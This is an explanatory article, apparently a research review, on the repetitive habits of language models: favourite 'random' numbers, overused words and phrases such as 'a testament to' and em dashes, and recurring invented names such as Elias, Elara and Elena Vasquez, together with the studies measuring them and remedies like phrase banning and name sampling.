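The table shows which number was most often the likeliest answer in each range. The percentages are shares of Ansari's results, not of answers, so 85% for 7 means that 7 was the likeliest answer in 85% of the tuned results.

| Range | Top favorite, tuned | Share of 33 tuned results | Top favorite, base | Share of 16 base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 91% | 3 | 81% |
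| 1 to 10 | 7 | 85% | 7 | 69% |
| 1 to 20 | 14 | 36% | 15 | 31% |
| 1 to 30 | 17 | 42% | 17 | 38% |
| 1 to 100 | 42 | 39% | 50 | 25% |

Models share favorite numbers, 3 and 7, in the two smallest ranges. They already favored these numbers before tuning, and post-training then made 3 and 7 dominant. In ranges that go above 10, no number leads in more than 42% of the results from tuned models, and nearly half of those results come from Qwen models.

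The folklore about 17 is partly true. With "Answer:" supplied, 17 was the favorite of seven of the 15 tuned models in the range 1 to 30. Those seven came from five developers, which is more agreement than chance would produce. But tuning raised the probability of 17 in only ten pairs and lowered it in five. Qwen3-1.7B gave 17 more than five times its fair share as a base model but only about a hundredth of that share after tuning, when it almost always said 15. Two tuned models from Google also differed, with gemma-3-4b picking 17 and the smaller gemma-3-1b picking 15. In the range 1 to 20, where people often call 17 the typical "random" choice, it was the favorite in only two of the 33 results.

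A model's favorite can also depend on the wording. Ansari found that Qwen3-8B gave 17 a probability of 96%. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) let the same model begin its reply in its own words, and it split almost evenly between 15 (53%) and 17 (47%). They also found that a small change inside a model can switch the favorite. With the range 1 to 40, Qwen3-4B chose 17 in 2% of its replies, but in 77% after they set a single neuron (one of the many intermediate values the network computes) to zero. They had searched for a neuron with this effect, so the result doesn't show where the preference came from, and they leave open how it arose in training.

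Sampling studies agree with Ansari's results for the small ranges, but less so for the large one. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, made 75,600 requests to six models in seven languages at six temperatures. The models mostly chose 3 when asked for a number from 1 to 5, and 7 from 1 to 10. From 1 to 100, the popular choices were 37, 47 and 73. In Ansari's 33 tuned results, one of those three was the favorite in nine, while 42 was the favorite in 13. The studies used mostly different models, and Ansari used only English.

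The strong preference for 7 varies with language. At a temperature of 2, Gemini 2.0 answered 7 every time in English but only 34% of the time in Japanese. Llama 3.1 favored 8 in Chinese and Russian. Coronado-Blázquez also read DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, which included proposals to roll dice, add up the digits of a date and run a Python program, though the model had no means of running one. It sometimes proposed about 40 numbers before answering, but its answers were almost as predictable as those of models that replied at once. Some of its final answers didn't match the number chosen in its reasoning.

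Older models also had different favorites. *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (2024) reports that Gemma and Llama-2 each put more than 60% of their probability on 5, while Mistral put more than 25% on 8.

### Larger commercial models

None of Ansari's models has more than 8 billion weights. The chatbots most people use are much larger, and their developers don't let outsiders read the full set of probabilities, so researchers have to count answers instead.

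When asked for a random number from 1 to 10, GPT, Claude and Gemini usually pick 7. The consultancy Springboards asked each model 100 times, and GPT answered 7 in 92 cases, Claude in 90 and Gemini in all 100. The figure of about 90% in *Catch-up service* is based on this test.

Large models differ in which number from 1 to 100 they favor and in how often they choose it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports 200 requests to each of six models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time. Gemini 3 Flash answered 42 in 91% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in 78%. Llama 3.3 70B chose 53 in 89%. GPT-5.4 was much less predictable. Its favorite, 73, made up only 11% of its answers, and it gave 59 different numbers, though a fair draw would produce about 87 in 200 tries. DeepSeek V3.2 most often chose 1, in 33% of cases, unlike the small models Ansari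 studied, which avoided the endpoints.

When the researchers told GPT-4o not to pick its favorite, 42, its answers still weren't random, and it chose 37 in 52% of cases. This resembles the runners-up that models shared in the One-Word Census, but the result covers only one model.

In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) used such differences to identify models. He gave 165 models ten one-word tasks in four languages, including picking random numbers from 1 to 10 and from 1 to 100, and collected about 326,000 responses. Across the tasks, a model typically gave its most common answer 71% of the time. He guessed each model's family by finding the other model with the most similar answers, and was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. He could not have done better than chance if all models had the same habits, but the test used words, colors and cities as well as numbers.

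### How people choose, and where models differ

People are also bad at picking random numbers. In a 1976 paper, the psychologists Michael Kubovy and Joseph Psotka reported asking 558 passersby for the first digit from 0 to 9 that came to mind. When they pooled the answers with those from three earlier studies, 28.4% of 1,770 people chose 7.

Kubovy and Psotka then tested whether people simply like 7. *Catch-up service* recounts that only about 17% chose it when the range was 6 to 15, and about as few did when the experimenter casually gave 7 as an example while asking. In the range 20 to 29, about 28% chose 27, but in the range 70 to 79, only about 15% chose 77, which Kubovy and Psotka thought looked too obvious. They concluded that people look for an answer that will seem spontaneous, and suggested that people choose 7 because every other digit has a drawback: 0 and 1 are endpoints, 5 is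 a traditional midpoint, and the rest are even or multiples of 3.

Later researchers turned this idea into a probability model, which Gauvrit and Delahaye (2011), in *A short note on number preference*, summarize. A person choosing a number $x$ tries to maximize the probability that an observer would think it random:

$$P(\text{random} \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid \text{random})\,P(\text{random})}{P(x)}$$

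A fair draw produces every digit equally often, so the numerator is the same for all digits. The best choice is therefore the digit with the smallest $P(x)$, the one people would least often reach by a simple rule such as "take the first" or "take an even number". On this account, 7 has none of the properties that people notice.

Culture also matters, since people in Nigeria favored 9 and people in Turkey favored 3. Gauvrit and Delahaye suggest combining the two explanations, because culture may influence which properties of a number people notice.

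The human account predicts some of the models' habits. Tuned models almost never pick endpoints, favor odd numbers when choosing from 1 to 100, and choose 7 from 1 to 10. However, they choose 7 far more often than people do, which the account doesn't explain. It also predicts that models avoid the midpoint, but they overwhelmingly favor 3 when choosing from 1 to 5. In larger ranges, the only midpoint avoidance Ansari found was slight, in tuned models choosing from 1 to 100. It is unclear whether models avoid multiples of 3. Tuned models favor primes over other odd numbers, but after Ansari removed the multiples of 5 from the range 1 to 30, the only other odd numbers left were 9, 21 and 27. All three are multiples of 3, so a preference for primes and an avoidance of multiples of 3 would produce the same result.

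Two of the tuned models' most common choices contradict the account. They most often pick 14 from 1 to 20, which is even, and 42 from 1 to 100, which is even and a multiple of 3. Coronado-Blázquez attributes the popularity of 42 to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, where it is the answer to the ultimate question. People trying to look spontaneous would presumably avoid such a famous number.

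Kubovy and Psotka's account doesn't mention round numbers, so Ansari says the models' avoidance of them has no counterpart in the human research he cites. But people seem to avoid them too. Coronado-Blázquez cites a YouTube channel's informal survey of 200,000 people, in which multiples of 10 were the least popular choices from 1 to 100. The popular choices included 37 and 73, which the participants had expected to be the rarest. Round numbers may be another kind of number that looks too orderly to be random. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* that two of five models, both commercial, also disfavor round numbers when asked which of two numbers they prefer.

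People and models both choose differently when asked for a series of random numbers instead of just one. Towse, Loetscher and Brugger (2014), in *Not all numbers are equal*, found that adults giving a series of numbers from 1 to 10 favored small ones, whereas most of Coronado-Blázquez's models, answering once per request, favored large ones. West and Potts asked models for series and found that every model used the numbers more evenly than when giving one at a time. The tuned models did this partly by avoiding repeats, which people also tend to see as less random. The base model repeated numbers about as often as chance would predict.

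Base models don't avoid round numbers, which is odd if models learn to do so from human writing, since base models are trained on so much of it. The worked examples in the base models' prompt may have affected their answers. Ansari suggests another possibility, that post-training data carries human habits of choosing numbers. He did not test this because, he says, the post-training data of the models he measured is not public. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* notes, however, that the full training pipeline of OLMo 2 is public. OLMo-2-7B had the fairest distribution in Ansari's comparison before tuning, but afterward its distance was 0.520 and it picked 17 most often. Researchers could search OLMo 2's training examples for requests for random numbers and see which answers they contain.

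## The words and sentence patterns that models overuse

A fair draw from 1 to 10 has a known distribution, but no rule fixes how often a writer should use the word "flickered". To judge whether a model overuses a word or phrase $p$, researchers divide its rate in the model's text by its rate in comparable human text:

$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{model}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

If a model's stories contain "flickered" 300 times per million words (60 times in 200,000) and human stories contain it 10 times per million (30 times in 3 million), the ratio is 30. Ratios for very rare expressions are less stable. If a phrase appears ten times in a million words of model text and once in 10 million words of human text, its ratio is 100, but a second human example would halve it. The model and human texts must also be in the same genre, since novelists write "whispered" far more often than journalists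 do.

### Stock phrases in fiction

*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) applied this ratio to fiction from 67 models. It listed each model's 120 most overused words and 40 most overused trigrams (three-word sequences left after removing common words such as "a"). "Flickered" was on the word lists of all but one model (98.5%). The trigram "voice barely whisper", from "voice barely above a whisper", was on the lists of 46 models (68.7%). "Said voice low" was on 61.2% of the lists and "air thick scent" on 49.3%. Some models repeat phrases so often that anyone who read a few of their stories would notice. Mistral Small 3.1, for example, produced "eyes never leaving" 102 times in response to 96 writing prompts.

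The trigrams are better evidence of overuse than the single words, although their percentages are lower. Paech and colleagues compared the trigrams with human fiction, but the single words with a general database of English word frequencies. "Muttered", "nodded" and "grinned" were each on more than 70% of the word lists, but human novelists would probably overuse them too, relative to general English.

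Professional writers also see the same faults in different models. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) hired 18 writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The writers agreed on seven kinds of flaw, including clichés and unnecessary explanation, and none of the three models wrote better than the others.

### Removing the phrases

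Paech and colleagues tried two ways of suppressing a model's stock phrases. In the first, whenever the model writes a banned phrase, a program goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. It multiplies the probability by $10^{-10s}$, where the user sets the strength $s$ between 0 and 1. At $s = 0.2$, this divides the probability by 100. A model writing an essay about tapestries can then still use the word "tapestry", because the word remains far more likely than any alternative even after the reduction.

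This method removed all the banned phrases from stories written by Google's Gemma 3 12B without lowering the stories' quality, as scored by GPT-5. However, going back so often cut the model's speed by 69% with 1,000 banned phrases and by 96% with 8,000.

The second method changes the model itself. At each point where a banned phrase began, Paech and colleagues trained the model to prefer other tokens that it had already rated as plausible. This removed 83% to 92% of the banned phrases from Gemma's stories and barely changed the quality scores that GPT-5 gave them. Ordinary DPO on the same examples removed 80% to 82% and lowered the scores by 5 to 13 points out of 100. On Llama 3.3 70B, the new method removed only 66%. Human readers might score the stories differently from GPT-5.

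The replacement tokens came from Gemma's own alternatives, so the model has other ways to continue when it writes "voice barely above a whisper". As with "oak", it rarely uses them.

### "A testament to"

Stock phrases also appear outside fiction. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) had models from five companies continue 500 British texts from many genres, given the first 500 words of each. The models used "testament to" 222 times per million words, about 32 times the human rate of 7 per million. The human collection has only about a million words, so its rate is based on roughly seven occurrences, but the gap is far too large to be chance. The models used the longer phrase "a testament to the" 163 times per million words, while the human texts never used it.

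The phrase appeared in instruction-tuned models from different companies but was rare or absent in base models. Milička and colleagues suggest that it spread when developers trained models on other models' text. The two groups' tasks differed slightly, because the base models received only the text to continue, while the tuned models were also told to match its style.

Models also share stock phrases in Czech, and these are not translations of the English ones. GPT-4 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and two Claude models each used "ať už jde o" ("whether it is about") between 113 and 178 times per million words. The phrase was not among the ten most common four-word sequences in the human Czech texts, where the tenth appeared only about 7 times per million words.

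Some overused words have the same meaning across languages. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) summarizes a study by Juzek, who compared GPT-4.1's writing with human news text in 34 languages. The model overused a verb meaning "emphasize" in 24 of them. By contrast, when models are asked to pick any word, their favorites differ in meaning from one language to the next. Juzek tested only one model, so other model families may not show the same pattern.

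### "Not X but Y"

Many readers associate chatbots with sentences like "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Rhetoricians call this figure epanorthosis, in which a speaker corrects a statement or replaces it with a stronger one. Paech and colleagues found that some models use the "It's not X, it's Y" form 6.3 times as often as people do. According to *Not X, but When* (2026), several models also use the Mandarin construction more densely than people do, and a larger share of their uses reject an idea that the context had not raised.

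Overuse depends heavily on genre. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) had three sizes of Claude write short English texts and counted uses of epanorthosis per 10,000 words. The models used it 33.5 times in speeches, compared with 14.9 for human speakers, but 1.3 times in informal answers to questions, compared with 8.2 for people. The rates were close in journalism, encyclopedia articles and argumentative essays. The models used it about half as often as people in fiction and about twice as often in academic abstracts, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

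Even the two clearest results are tentative. Boggia compared seven genres, and neither result remains statistically significant after a strict correction for running that many tests. The human speeches were also old, including some by Jefferson and Lincoln, so part of the difference may come from changes in public speaking.

The counting program also made many errors. Boggia checked an Italian version against 206 hand-labeled passages. When the program flagged a passage, it was right 82% of the time for model text but only 17% for human text, where it mistook ordinary contrasts for epanorthosis. *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history* (Dolan, 2026) reports that only 26 of the passages came from models, so the 82% is uncertain. If the English version made similar errors, the human rates were too high. The true overuse in speeches would then be larger than Boggia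 reported, and the underuse in informal answers would be smaller.

The English test covered only Claude, so it can't show whether other model families have the same pattern. Boggia's Italian tests also included a Qwen model. In argumentative essays, Claude used the figure 56.9 times per 10,000 words and Qwen2.5-7B used it 51.3 times, compared with about 12 in human text. In speeches, the rates were 39.6 for Claude, 64.5 for Qwen and about 14 for people. The samples are small, but they suggest that two independently trained families overuse the figure in the same genres. A one-line instruction to avoid it cut Claude's rate by about 70% in both genres.

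### The em dash

The em dash is the best-known supposed sign of machine writing, but models differ greatly in how much they use it. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) asked twelve models from five developers for essays of about 1,000 words on everyday topics. It then repeated the request with an instruction to write plain paragraphs without markdown, the simple code that chatbots use for headings, bold text and lists. The table gives em dashes per 1,000 words for some of the models.

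| Writer | Ordinary request | Told to avoid markdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Eight published human essays | 3.23 | n/a |

OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek each had a model that used the em dash at more than twice the human average, while the two Llama models never used it. The human essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12 em dashes per 1,000 words, so even GPT-4.1's rate was within the range of individual writers. Frequent em dashes are therefore weak evidence that a model wrote a text.

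Freeburg proposes that models learn from markdown text to mark boundaries with dashes, and that post-training then strengthens or weakens the habit. Models told to avoid markdown would then keep using em dashes because these are also normal punctuation. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 fit this account, but Claude and Gemini dropped nearly all their em dashes even though the instruction didn't mention them. The only base model tested, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote four em dashes in 8,186 words, well below the human average, so the test gives no sign of overuse before post-training.

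### How models can share habits and still be identifiable

Bruckner's one-word tasks often identified a model's family, and longer answers can identify the model itself. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, using the same prompts for all five. A classifier trained on 10,000 answers from each model named the right model for 97.1% of the remaining answers, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

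Much of the information that identifies a model is in its choice of words. When Sun and colleagues removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words of each answer, accuracy was still 88.9%. When they shuffled the letters, it fell to 39.1%. The words that distinguish the models are mostly ordinary. GPT-4o favored "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favored "according to" and "based on" and used "the" and "and" less than the others did. Accuracy was still 91.4% after another model paraphrased the answers, so the models also differ in what they include.

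Shared habits and high accuracy are compatible because the classifier compares models with one another, whereas the overuse ratio compares them with people. A simplified classifier shows how this works. Suppose a text is equally likely to come from model A or model B, and treat each word as an independent draw. The evidence in favor of A, in bits, is then

$$\log_2 \frac{P(A \mid \text{text})}{P(B \mid \text{text})} = \sum_w n_w \log_2 \frac{a_w}{b_w}$$

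Here $n_w$ is the number of times word $w$ appears in the text, and $a_w$ and $b_w$ are the two models' rates for it. If both models use "testament" 200 times per million words, its term is $\log_2 1$, or zero, however rarely people use the word. If A uses "overall" twice as often as B, each "overall" adds one bit and doubles the odds in favor of A. Ten such clues raise even odds to 1,024 to 1. Answers often run to hundreds of words, so many slight differences can add up to near certainty. Sun and colleagues' main classifier is a neural network and more complex than this, but a simple classifier that used only words and word pairs still reached 85.5%.

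In poetry, some words are common across models, while others are common in only one model family. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected more than 1.1 million English poems from 16 open-weight models. Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Human poets like the word too, so this shows agreement among the models but doesn't by itself establish overuse. "Plea" appeared in 26% to 53% of the poems by Gemma 3 models, but in no more than 2% of those by any other model.

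Some invented words appear in only one model family. Only OpenAI's GPT-OSS wrote "dimened", apparently meaning "dimmed", and only Qwen wrote "unrelentless". Such a word is almost enough to identify the model, but "unrelentless" occurred in just 20 of roughly 350,000 Qwen poems, so invented words can't explain a classifier's success. Others are technical faults, such as OLMo's "donsystem", which seems to be "don't" with the wrong token in place of the apostrophe.

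Models from the same developer are harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues' classifier correctly identified which of four sizes of Qwen2.5 had produced a text only 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that models from the same developer used modestly more similar wording in their explanations of statistics questions.

A model that a classifier can identify may still resemble some models much more than others. When Sun and colleagues trained the classifier without Grok's answers and then made it assign those answers to one of the other models, it chose GPT-4o for 82.8% of them. High accuracy therefore shows that models differ consistently, though the differences may be small.

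### How the favorite words change

"Delve" became the standard example of a word that chatbots overuse, and researchers tentatively trace the overuse to human ratings of answers. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked 14,484 words through 2.5 million scientific papers published from 2015 to 2025. "Delve" was nearly absent before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. Another 70 words, including "realm" and "intricate", also rose and then fell, but 796 words, including "underscore" and "emphasize", rose after 2022 and stayed high. Plain words such as "good" and "happen" declined.

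These papers give only indirect evidence about models, because people choose when to use a chatbot and what to delete from its text. Bekkerman and colleagues think newer models and greater public awareness both contributed to the decline in the use of "delve".

People have also begun to use some of these words and marks more, which makes overuse harder to measure. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes research showing that the use of "delve" and similar words rose abruptly in podcasts and academic talks after ChatGPT's release. Em dashes have become more common in medical preprints, according to *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), and in press releases from the US Congress, according to *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026). Comparing models with recent human text would therefore make their overuse look smaller, a problem that samples from before ChatGPT avoid.

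By autumn 2026, some leading models used fewer em dashes than people do. The broadest figures come from *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), published by Graphite, a company that sells search-optimization services. *AI Tells* compares 10,000 human articles with 90,000 articles that nine models wrote on the same topics. GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than people had before ChatGPT. Gemini 3.1 Pro also used them much less often than people, and Claude Opus 5 used them about as often as people.

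Freeburg's counts independently support the decline for OpenAI, where em dashes fell from 10.62 per 1,000 words in GPT-4.1 to 1.43 in GPT-5.4. They don't show a decline for Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.6 still wrote nearly three times as many em dashes as the human average in early 2026. Anthropic may have changed the habit between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, or Claude may use fewer em dashes in articles than in essays.

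New markers have appeared as the old ones faded. Druck found that GPT-6 Astra uses corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not simply" about 12 times as often as people, and that Claude Opus 5 uses "less like a … and more like" about 105 times as often. Gemini 3.1 Pro uses intensifiers such as "absolutely" 13 times as often as people. The finding on corrective phrases has some outside support. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes a rise in these phrases, including "rather than", in research papers on language processing.

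In Druck's analysis, 65% of nearly 13,000 markers (overused words and phrases) were unique to a single model family, as the "goblins" of GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 were. Even the closely related GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra shared only 45% of the markers found in either.

A model that stops overusing well-known markers such as "delve" doesn't necessarily write more like a person. GPT-6 Astra used these markers 29% less often than people did, but its overall mix of words was further from that of human writers than GPT-4.1's was. Claude Opus 5's mix, in contrast, was closer to that of human writers than Claude Opus 4's.

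## The same character names and stories

Character names are among the words models repeat most. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Sil Hamilton and David Mimno of Cornell University collected 20,000 stories from four small models: OLMo 7B Think, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. They gave each model five nearly identical requests, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each.

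### Eleven words in 88% of the stories

Hamilton and Mimno had another model list the first names, professions and settings in each story. From the words that at least two of the four models had used, they kept the 11 most common as core words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the setting "lighthouse", and the professions keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. At least one of these words appears in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appears in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1%, "Elias" in 26.5%, "Mara" in 16.7% and "Elara" in 13.1%. Of Claude's stories, 56% are titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

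The models share the lighthouse much more than they share the names. The table gives uses per million words.

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini | OLMo 7B Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |

The name Elias appears mainly in Gemini's stories, Mara in GPT's and Elara in OLMo's. Claude writes about lighthouses most often but hardly uses any of the three names. The rates count every mention of a name, so "Mara" has about twice the rate of "Elias" across all the stories even though it appears in fewer of them. A story with a Mara mentions her about 20 times, and a story with an Elias mentions him about six times.

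Only about a quarter of the stories contain an Elias, so Gizmodo's *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named ‘Elias Thorne’?* was wrong to report that Elias the lighthouse keeper appeared in two-thirds of them. The study's figure of 66.6% covers stories with some combination of "lighthouse", "Elias" and "keeper", and many of those must contain only one or two of the words.

### The search through the training data

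Hamilton and Mimno first checked whether the models were imitating published fiction. In a collection of 2,700 English novels from 2007 to 2021, "Elias" appears 2.7 times per million words, about 900 times less often than in the models' stories. The name is also rare in amateur fiction, appearing in only 50 of 272,600 stories from a Reddit writing forum.

They then examined OLMo 3, whose training data are public. Its pretraining collection has about 3.9 billion documents, too many to read, so they trained a small program to pick out the fiction. They also used it to find 78,958 stories in the post-training data. The next table compares these sources, again in uses per million words.

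| Word | Published novels | OLMo 3 pretraining fiction | OLMo 3 post-training stories | Stories OLMo writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |

The core words are rare in pretraining fiction. The three names are clearly more common in the post-training stories, but OLMo still uses "Elara" about 60 times as often as those stories do, and "lighthouse" nearly 200 times as often. OLMo's own rates make a fairer comparison with the training data than the four-model average Hamilton and Mimno used, because outsiders can't check what the other three models were trained on.

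The order of the names also points to post-training. Elara is the most common of the three in the post-training stories, followed by Elias, then Mara, and OLMo's own stories have the same order. Pretraining fiction has the reverse order. But with only three names, this match would happen by chance one time in six, and the professions don't follow the pattern. "Mayor" is almost three times as common as "keeper" in the post-training stories, but OLMo writes "keeper" more often.

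### Whether preference data is the cause

Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories, or just under 4%, contain any core word. These stories are spread unevenly across the stages of training.

| Stage | Stories | Stories with a core word | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning (SFT) | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

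Hamilton and Mimno conclude that small datasets can have a disproportionate influence when used with powerful training methods. The shares fit that idea, since the later stages are richer in core words and preference tuning can amplify small differences in its data. But about two-thirds of the core stories are in the instruction-tuning data, so the counts also fit an earlier cause.

Hamilton and Mimno's counts for preference tuning also cover only the preferred answers. If the name Elias appears equally often in the preferred and rejected answers, training on those pairs with DPO does little to make the model favor it. The counts therefore can't show whether lighthouse stories were more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones.

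Hamilton and Mimno found documents that contain the words, but they didn't train a model without those documents to see whether the name Elias disappeared. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) overstates this finding when it describes the study as tracing the pattern all the way to its source documents. Hamilton and Mimno also tested only a finished OLMo model, so their study doesn't show at which stage of training the lighthouse became common in its stories.

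Hamilton and Mimno suggest that the models may default to safe material. Many of OLMo 3's post-training stories are fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, and some contain crude humor or adult content. If training discourages copyrighted characters and adult material, quiet tales about clockmakers might be what remains. They leave this idea for future work, and nobody has tested it yet. It also doesn't explain why models choose a lighthouse over a farm or a school, since many of the 75,905 stories without a core word are presumably harmless too.

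### The WildChat explanation

Press reports offered a more specific origin. Cole (2026), in *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'*, quotes an email in which Hamilton connects the stories to WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT. According to Hamilton, 166 of the conversations contain the name Elias and are in the familiar lighthouse style. He said that models trained on WildChat copied the style, and that developers unknowingly spread it by using those models to write new training data. Gizmodo presented WildChat as part of the study's own explanation.

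The study doesn't identify WildChat as the origin, and its figures give little support to the idea. Only 2.6% of the stories in datasets derived from WildChat contain a core word, which is below the average for all post-training stories. The rate is 20.4% in a dataset that teaches models to follow several instructions at once. WildChat still matters because it supplied three-quarters of the post-training stories and at least half of those with a core word.

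A low rate in OLMo 3's data doesn't refute Hamilton's account either, because he was describing how the habit began in older models. Researchers could test the account by checking whether models that predate WildChat, or whose developers never used text derived from it, also write about Elias.

### Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen

Models differ in which names they reuse when asked to invent an expert. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked Claude, GPT and Gemini models 30 times each to invent one expert. Claude Sonnet 4 used the name Elena Vasquez in 66% of its replies, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used Aris Thorne in 93%. The highest rate for any single name from a GPT model was 23%, for Elara Voss.

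When asked for a pair, Claude Sonnet 4 put Elena Vasquez with Marcus Chen 23% of the time, and Gemini put Aris Thorne with Lena Petrova 37% of the time. Elara Voss did not regularly appear with any one partner. Some Claude models also repeated a trio, adding a woman named Amara Okafor or Amara Okonkwo to Vasquez and Chen. The trio appeared in 20% of Claude Opus 4's replies to requests for three experts, but never in Sonnet 4's.

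The names Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen do seem to appear together more often than chance would predict, but much of the pairing comes from each name being common on its own. Brzozowski and Chung write that such pairs occur far more often than chance would predict, which is a stronger claim than their table supports. In the pair test, Sonnet 4 used Elena Vasquez in 60% of replies and Marcus Chen in 30%. If it had chosen the names independently, both would have appeared in 18% of replies, compared with the actual 23%. Across all nine Claude models, the same calculation predicts about 13 joint appearances, and there were 26.

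A character's role affects the name too. Sonnet 4 never used the name Marcus Chen when inventing a single expert, although it usually gave that name to a second scientist. Brzozowski and Chung cite a blog post by Jochen Voss, who asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a software developer's name 100 times and got Marcus Chen every time.

### Why the names fade

The name Elena Vasquez became less common in later Claude models. Brzozowski and Chung describe a steady decline from 73% to 7% and attribute it to active suppression by the developer. In their table, the name appears in 66% of replies from Sonnet 4, followed in order of release by 30%, 16%, 6%, 23%, 30%, 23%, 6% and 10%. The rate drops sharply after Sonnet 4 but then fluctuates. Each model received only 30 requests, so 6% and 23% correspond to two replies and seven, a difference that could be chance.

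A decline also doesn't show that Anthropic tried to remove the name. New training data or a different post-training process could have unintentionally replaced one favorite with another. This seems to have happened before. Elena Rodriguez, an earlier Claude favorite that Brzozowski and other colleagues had recovered from models fine-tuned on Claude's text, appeared in 16% of Opus 4's replies and in none of Sonnet 4.5's. A developer might well remove a name that users mock, but only the developer or the training data could provide evidence of that.

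### What the names suggest about their origin

Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models and found that the repeated names varied by both model and language. The models thus all tend to reuse names, and some share a setting, but the names themselves vary, much like the numbers the models choose most often from 1 to 100.

Some names appear in more than one model family, however. OLMo often uses the name Elara, which is also the first name of GPT's invented expert. In Jochen Voss's test, Claude often gave spaceship pilots the surname Voss. Brzozowski and Chung cite the name researcher Laura Wattenberg, who called Elara the default female name in AI-generated fiction and found it in output from three major chatbots. Copying between models could explain why several families use the same unusual name, but the families could also have learned it from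 the same text.

Other writers have proposed sources for particular names. The blogger Guillaume Laforge found "Dr. Thorne" 204 times in the descriptions of 26 science-fiction books in a public dataset. The journalist Max Read suggested that Elara Voss combines Lilian Voss from *World of Warcraft* with Elara Dorne from a *Star Wars* game. Both guesses are plausible, but neither explains why a model would produce that name rather than the many others in its training data. As Brzozowski and Chung point out, Laforge's count also doesn't account for the full name Aris Thorne, which Gemini used almost every time.

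### What happens when users ban a name

The usual remedy is to tell a model which names to avoid. To test it, Mozo Quesada and colleagues measured the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories have the same name:

$$SR = \frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i - 1)}{N(N - 1)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of characters and $c_i$ is the number with name $i$. Suppose that 20 of 100 characters are named Elara, 10 are named Elias and the other 70 all have different names. The chance of a match is then (20 × 19 + 10 × 9) / (100 × 99), or 4.7%. With ordinary requests, the chance of a match averaged 7.3% across the 20 models.

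When the researchers gave models a fixed list of banned names, the models began to repeat other names instead. They also invented more names, and the share of names found on civil registers fell by more than half. Similarly, models that avoided a favorite fruit or number often settled on another.

In a different procedure that worked much better, the model first writes the story with placeholders for the characters' names. It then proposes several sets of names and estimates a probability for each, and a program picks one set. This alone reduced matches by 89% on average. When the program also counted the names already used and favored rarer ones, the chance of a match fell to 0.4%, and the share of real names stayed close to its usual level. The models can therefore produce many suitable names, but they rarely do when writing a story in the ordinary way.

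### Invented researchers in academic databases

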